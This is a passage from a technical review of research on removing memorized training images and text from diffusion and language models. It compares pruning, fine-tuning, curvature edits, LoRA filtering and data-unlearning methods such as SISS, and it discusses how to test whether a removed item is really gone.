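If the neurons only start the process, a different input might start it another way. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding DoRI*, tested this on NeMo and on a second pruning method, Wanda, which deletes the roughly 1 percent of weights in certain other layers that matter most for the memorized prompt. After pruning, they used a program to adjust the text vectors, without requiring them to correspond to any words, and checked whether the model produced the photograph again. They counted an image as recovered if at least one of ten outputs had an SSCD score above 0.7.

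| Model and pruning method | Recovered with the original prompt | Recovered with adjusted text vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, Wanda | 0% | 53% |

Pruning stopped the prompts from producing the pictures, but most of the pictures were still stored in the model. Changing a prompt's padding may work similarly.

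Kowalczuk and colleagues checked whether the text vectors, rather than the pruned model, could have supplied the recovered photographs. The program had used the training image to adjust these vectors, and a prompt's vectors contain about 59,000 numbers, enough to hold some information about the image. With enough adjustment, the program could even make the model produce pictures it had not memorized. The researchers therefore limited the adjustment and ran the same test on other training images. The model reproduced at most 2 percent of the images it had not memorized, and reproducing such an image reliably took more than ten times as much adjustment. The pruned model must therefore have supplied most of each recovered photograph.

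Deleting 10 percent of the weights with Wanda, instead of 1 percent, prevented the images from being recovered but made the model's ordinary pictures much worse. Repeating NeMo for each newly found set of text vectors still left images recoverable.

The researchers then looked for evidence that a memorized image is stored in one location. For a single image, they started the adjustment from 100 random sets of text vectors. All 100 sets produced the image once adjusted, and they were farther apart after the adjustment than before. The network's activity also varied about as much among these 100 inputs as among prompts for 100 different memorized images.

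Both pruning methods select weights by activity, so they selected different weights for different inputs that produced the same image. Wanda's selections for two such inputs overlapped by less than 60 percent in most layers. NeMo's overlapped by about 60 percent in the first layer, where it finds most of its neurons. The measured overlap was higher in deeper layers, partly because the researchers counted it as 100 percent when NeMo selected no neurons.

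This is strong evidence that no small set of neurons controls every route to an image, but weaker evidence about where the image is stored. Different text vectors will cause different activity in the layers that read them, even if the model later uses the same weights to draw the image each time. Kowalczuk and colleagues found similar variation in the rest of the denoiser, but measured activity only at the first denoising step, before most of the image has formed.

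### Retraining the whole denoiser

Since pruning failed, Kowalczuk and colleagues tried fine-tuning all the denoiser's weights. They first used the pruned model to generate new images with similar content to each memorized image, to serve as substitutes. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly searched for text vectors that still produced the memorized image and trained the model to produce a substitute from those vectors instead. They also trained on ordinary captioned images to preserve the model's other abilities.

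After five passes, adjusted text vectors recovered 2 percent of the memorized images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 6 percent from version 2.0. FID on version 1.4 improved slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6. Training only a LoRA didn't work, which is consistent with the images being spread through the network.

The final test used the same kind of search as the training, so a different search might recover more. Developers also have to know which images their model has memorized before they can use this method.

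### Recall and general ability in language models

Experiments on text suggest why memorized items are hard to separate from the rest of a model. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, took saved versions of Pythia, an open family of language models, and continued training each one twice, once with a set of new passages and once without. The two resulting models differed only in whether they had trained on those passages.

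Versions saved later in Pythia's original training, which predict text better, memorized longer stretches of the new passages. The models also usually memorized normal passages better than the same passages with their tokens shuffled. If a model stored each passage as an arbitrary string, token order should make little difference.

The researchers next tested which parts of the prompt the model used. They replaced the model's internal state at one prompt token with the state from unrelated text, then checked whether the next memorized token changed. Many tokens didn't depend on the prompt in this test. A closing bracket, for example, depended on the opening bracket just before it. The model seemed to have memorized some tokens and filled in the rest from general language patterns.

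Huang and colleagues also copied internal states from the model that had trained on the passages into the one that hadn't. The second model could then produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four in a row. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when that layer's calculation used the second model's own weights. A few early layers differed more between the two models and probably held more of the memorized information. They conclude that recall and general ability are so closely linked that removing one will probably damage the other. The experiment used a small model with 160 million weights, so the results may differ in larger models.

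Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, had more success separating the two. They used curvature, which describes how sharply a model's error rises when its weights move in a given direction. The error on one memorized passage rises steeply in certain directions, because a small change can spoil exact recall, but these directions differ from passage to passage.

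Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 passages, and another has a curvature of 100 for one passage and zero for the others. The average curvature is 1 for the first direction but only 0.1 for the second. Averaging over many passages therefore makes directions used for individual passages look flat.

The researchers split each weight matrix into parts, each connecting an input pattern j to an output pattern i, and estimated the average curvature of each part:

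curvature ≈ λᵢ · μⱼ

Here μⱼ measures how strongly input pattern j occurs in typical text, and λᵢ measures how strongly the model's error depends on output pattern i. In three of the 32 layers of OLMo 2 7B, they kept enough of the highest-curvature parts to make up 60 percent of the total and set the rest to zero.

The table compares this edit with two others. One drops the weakest components of the weight matrices without measuring curvature. The other, BalancedSubnet, uses known memorized passages to find weights to switch off. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

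| Edit | Web passages recited exactly | Historical quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Low-curvature parts removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Weakest components removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

BalancedSubnet worked well on web passages like those it used to choose the weights, but much less well on the quotations. The other two edits reduced both kinds of recitation without training on any memorized passages, although the researchers used some to decide which layers to edit. Measuring curvature made little difference in this model but helped more in a smaller version with 1 billion weights, where it left 28 percent of the quotations, compared with 40 percent when the researchers dropped the weakest components.

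The curvature edit affected some abilities much more than others. The model kept 95 to 106 percent of its original scores on logical reasoning, and 93 to 99 percent on questions that came with a source text. It kept only 74 to 86 percent on factual questions it had to answer from memory, and 66 to 74 percent on arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rare facts, dropping by 78 percent for naming companies' chief executives but barely changing for countries' largest cities.

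The two studies reach different conclusions, but their findings could both hold because reciting a passage may need both general language skills and some narrow directions that few other tasks use. Removing those directions would then stop the recitation and leave logical reasoning intact. It would also harm arithmetic and recall of rare facts if they depend on similar directions. Merullo and colleagues don't claim that their edit fully removes memorized text, and they expect some of it to return after further training.

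They also tried the method on an image classifier they trained with wrong labels on 10 percent of its images. Before the edit, the classifier gave the memorized wrong label for 81.6 percent of the mislabeled images. Afterwards it did so for 3.5 percent, and accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. A memorized label is much simpler than a memorized picture, so this result doesn't show that the edit would work on an image generator.

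### Filtering shared add-ons

*Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* applies a related idea to image generators. People share LoRAs online, which are add-ons that give a model a new style or character, but they usually don't share the training images. Without those images, a website that hosts LoRAs can't search for copies, but it can compare a LoRA's weights with those of the original model.

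The method splits the add-on into components, each with an input direction and an output direction, and scores how well each component fits the original model's main directions:

score = (share of the input direction that lies within the main directions) · (share of the output direction that does)

If the main directions make up half of all directions on each side, a random component scores about 0.25. The strict version of the filter deletes every component that scores below this level.

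To test the idea, the researchers trained an add-on on data in which 50 images appeared 50 times each. When they kept only the high-scoring components, the outputs resembled the repeated images no more than the original model's outputs did. When they kept only the low-scoring components, the copying continued and the pictures looked worse.

With an add-on trained on celebrity faces, the strict filter lowered the average SSCD score from 0.93 to 0.44 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.84 to 0.67 on SDXL. The SDXL score is just below the 0.7 threshold that Kowalczuk and colleagues used in their pruning tests, but above the looser threshold of 0.5. Automatic ratings of the pictures' attractiveness rose on both models.

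*Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* gives better evidence of a separable part than the pruning experiments do, but its setting is easier because the original model's weights, from before the add-on, are available for comparison. Nobody has a similar reference for photographs that the original model memorized in its own training. The main tests also didn't include a search for text vectors that might bring the images back.

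### Erasing a concept or removing one image

Most work on unlearning in image models tries to erase a concept, such as nudity or a painter's style. Removing a training item is a narrower task, because a developer who removes one photograph of a car still wants the model to draw cars. Erasing Ann Graham Lotz as a concept to remove one photograph of her would also prevent the model from drawing new portraits of her.

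Concept erasure can also fail to remove a memorized image. Kowalczuk and colleagues applied two methods, ESD and Concept Ablation, to memorized images in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Adjusted text vectors still recovered 98 percent of the images after ESD and 97 percent after Concept Ablation. The researchers suggest that these methods fail because they train against a single prompt or variants of it, while many other inputs can produce the same image.

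Removing one item has a clearer definition of success. In *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025) say the ideal result is a model that behaves as if it had been trained from scratch without the item. Such a model might still produce something similar if it learned to do so from the remaining images.

The simplest approach is to continue training on the other images, but this changes the removed image's influence only slowly. Another is to train the model to make larger errors on the removed image, but this quickly damages everything else. Alberti and colleagues combine the two in a method called SISS:

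loss = n/(n − k) · (average error on all images) − (1 + s) · k/(n − k) · (average error on the removed images)

Here n is the number of training images and k is the number to remove. When s = 0, the loss is the average error on the remaining images. For example, if ten images have an average error of 0.5 and the one to remove has an error of 0.2, the loss is 0.533, the average error of the other nine. A larger s pushes the model further away from the removed image.

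Calculating the two errors separately would require running the denoiser twice. SISS runs it once by adding noise to either a training image or an image to be removed, chosen at random, and using the resulting noisy image for both errors. It weights each error according to how likely its image was to have produced that noisy image. To keep training stable, the researchers set s so that the part that removes an image is only about a tenth as strong as the part that preserves the others.

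SISS was tested by removing six celebrity faces, each from a separate model. To check each removal, noise was added to the face, and the model's restoration was compared with the original. SISS lowered the SSCD similarity score from 0.87 to 0.36 after 60 training steps without reducing image quality. Continued training on only the other faces left the score at 0.87. Training only to increase the error on the face being removed lowered the score to 0.02, but the model could no longer draw faces.

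Stable Diffusion was harder because each memorized prompt had only one training image. Alberti and colleagues generated 128 pictures per prompt and sorted them into copies and new pictures. They also had to reword many of the 45 prompts by hand, because the original wording produced only copies. SISS succeeded for almost 90 percent of the prompts, meaning that none of 16 outputs was a copy and image quality stayed acceptable.

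The result was weaker under a harder test, in which Kowalczuk and colleagues adjusted the text vectors and recovered 39 percent of the images after SISS. Some of these had never been removed. An earlier version of the paper, *Finding DoRI* (2025), reports that the researchers couldn't assemble the pictures SISS needs for 9 of the 112 images, which would account for about 8 of the 39 percentage points.

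Shi, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *ReTrack*, object that deliberately increasing the error on an image can damage the model. Their method instead adds noise to the removed image and trains the denoiser to produce a weighted average of other training images. The weights come from the formula for the ideal denoiser, so the network learns the estimate that would have been best if the removed image had never been in the training set. To save time, they use only the few images nearest to the removed one, since the others have almost no weight. Training on so few images could make the model more likely to copy one of them, especially if the removed image has few close neighbours.

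### Removed images that come back

Most tests check an image immediately after its removal. A company that receives removal requests over several years would keep changing the same model, and each change could affect earlier removals. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* by removing up to 300 faces, one after another, from a model trained on 30,000.

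A face counted as forgotten if the model's reconstruction of it had an SSCD score below 0.7. The table shows what share of the faces forgotten immediately after removal scored 0.7 or higher at the end. The program did not train on these faces again in between.

| Method | Returned after 50 removals | Returned after 300 removals |
|---|---|---|
| SISS | 2.0% | 7.9% |
| ReTrack | 2.2% | 49.8% |
| EraseDiff | 12.3% | 53.9% |
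| Kim and colleagues' method | 0% | 3.1% |

EraseDiff trains the denoiser to output random noise for the removed image. It had the lowest SSCD scores of any method immediately after each removal, but more than half of the removed faces later returned. A low score right after removal is therefore weak evidence that the model won't reproduce the image later.

Kim and colleagues looked for early signs that a face would return. After removing it, they searched for a slightly altered version that the model could still denoise well:

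ease of recovery = (error on the removed face − lowest error found nearby) ÷ error on the removed face

If the error is 0.10 on the face itself and 0.06 on a slightly altered version, the score is 0.4. Depending on the method, faces that later returned had the higher score in 67 to 75 percent of comparisons with faces that didn't, where chance would give 50 percent.

The paper's method uses this finding. At each training step, it searches for the altered version that the model denoises best and applies SISS to that version instead of the original. Fewer faces returned, which supports the paper's explanation, although the search may also help simply by varying the training. After 300 removals, FID was 23.1, compared with 21.8 for SISS.

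### Unlearning in code models

Researchers have done much less of this work on code. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) describes unlearning for code generation as largely unexplored. *Scrub It Out!* (2025) is one of the few attempts to unlearn sensitive material that code models have memorized.

The closest detailed evidence comes from prose. Chen and colleagues, who developed ParaPO, also tried two unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B to remove a collection of book passages. Copying from that collection fell from 15.6 percent to 0.4 percent or less with both methods. Copying from web pages fell only from 33.4 to about 28 percent, as a developer removing particular books would want. But the model's score for reciting other famous texts on request also fell, from 26.5 to 17.0.

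After a developer removes the sensor function from a code model, the model may still write a reworded version with the same constants, so tests of removal would have to run the code as well as compare its wording. Many files also share code with others, so increasing the model's error on a whole file would make it worse at writing the routine loop as well as the calibration constants. The developer would have to target only the distinctive parts.

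### Testing whether an item is gone

Trying only the original prompt is the weakest test of removal, because a small change to the model may stop that prompt from working while other prompts still retrieve the item. Huang and colleagues showed this on GPT-Neo 125M, a small language model that had memorized a set of 50-token passages. After two kinds of unlearning, the original prompts returned 22 percent of the passages in full. When the researchers also tried prompts that started or ended in a different place, or had a word replaced by a similar one, the figure rose to 56 percent. A third method, which switched off neurons, worked better against these prompts but often made the model repeat itself.

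The curvature edit has a similar but smaller weakness. Changing where the prompt started or ended raised the average length of exact recall from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

Comparing the edited model with one retrained from scratch is a much stronger test. Alberti and colleagues could do this because their model was small. They trained it on handwritten digits and a single picture of a T-shirt, which made up 1 percent of the training data. They counted T-shirts among about 30,000 outputs. They also scored the T-shirt's probability under each model, with higher scores meaning less probable.

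| Model | T-shirts in output | Improbability score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.74% | 1.00 |
| Retrained without the T-shirt | 0% | 6.17 |
| Original, trained further on digits only | 0.04% | 1.19 |
| Original, after SISS | 0% | 8.09 |

Further training on digits cut the share of pictures showing T-shirts to 0.04 percent. Someone who generated 1,000 pictures would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no T-shirts, and might conclude that the model could no longer draw them. But the improbability score was almost the same as the original model's and far below the retrained model's, so the network still treated the T-shirt much as it had before.

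SISS overcorrected, making the T-shirt picture less probable than in a model that had never trained on it. This prevents copies, but an unusually high score could reveal that the developer had removed the picture.

Another test measures how quickly the model relearns the item. The tester takes the edited model and a comparison model that was never trained on the item, trains both on a few examples, and counts the steps each needs to reproduce it. If the comparison model needs 1,000 steps and the edited model only 50, the edit probably left most of the item in the weights. A removed item can also return without further training on it. Kim and colleagues cite work on recovery after fine-tuning with unrelated prompts, and in their own experiment, faces returned while the model was learning to forget other faces.

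When a model is too large to retrain, researchers could check a removal with less computation by comparing the removed photograph with similar pictures that the model never trained on. They could use López Amado and colleagues' critical scale, which was much higher for repeated training images than for new ones. If the removal worked, the photograph's critical scale should be about the same as that of the new pictures.
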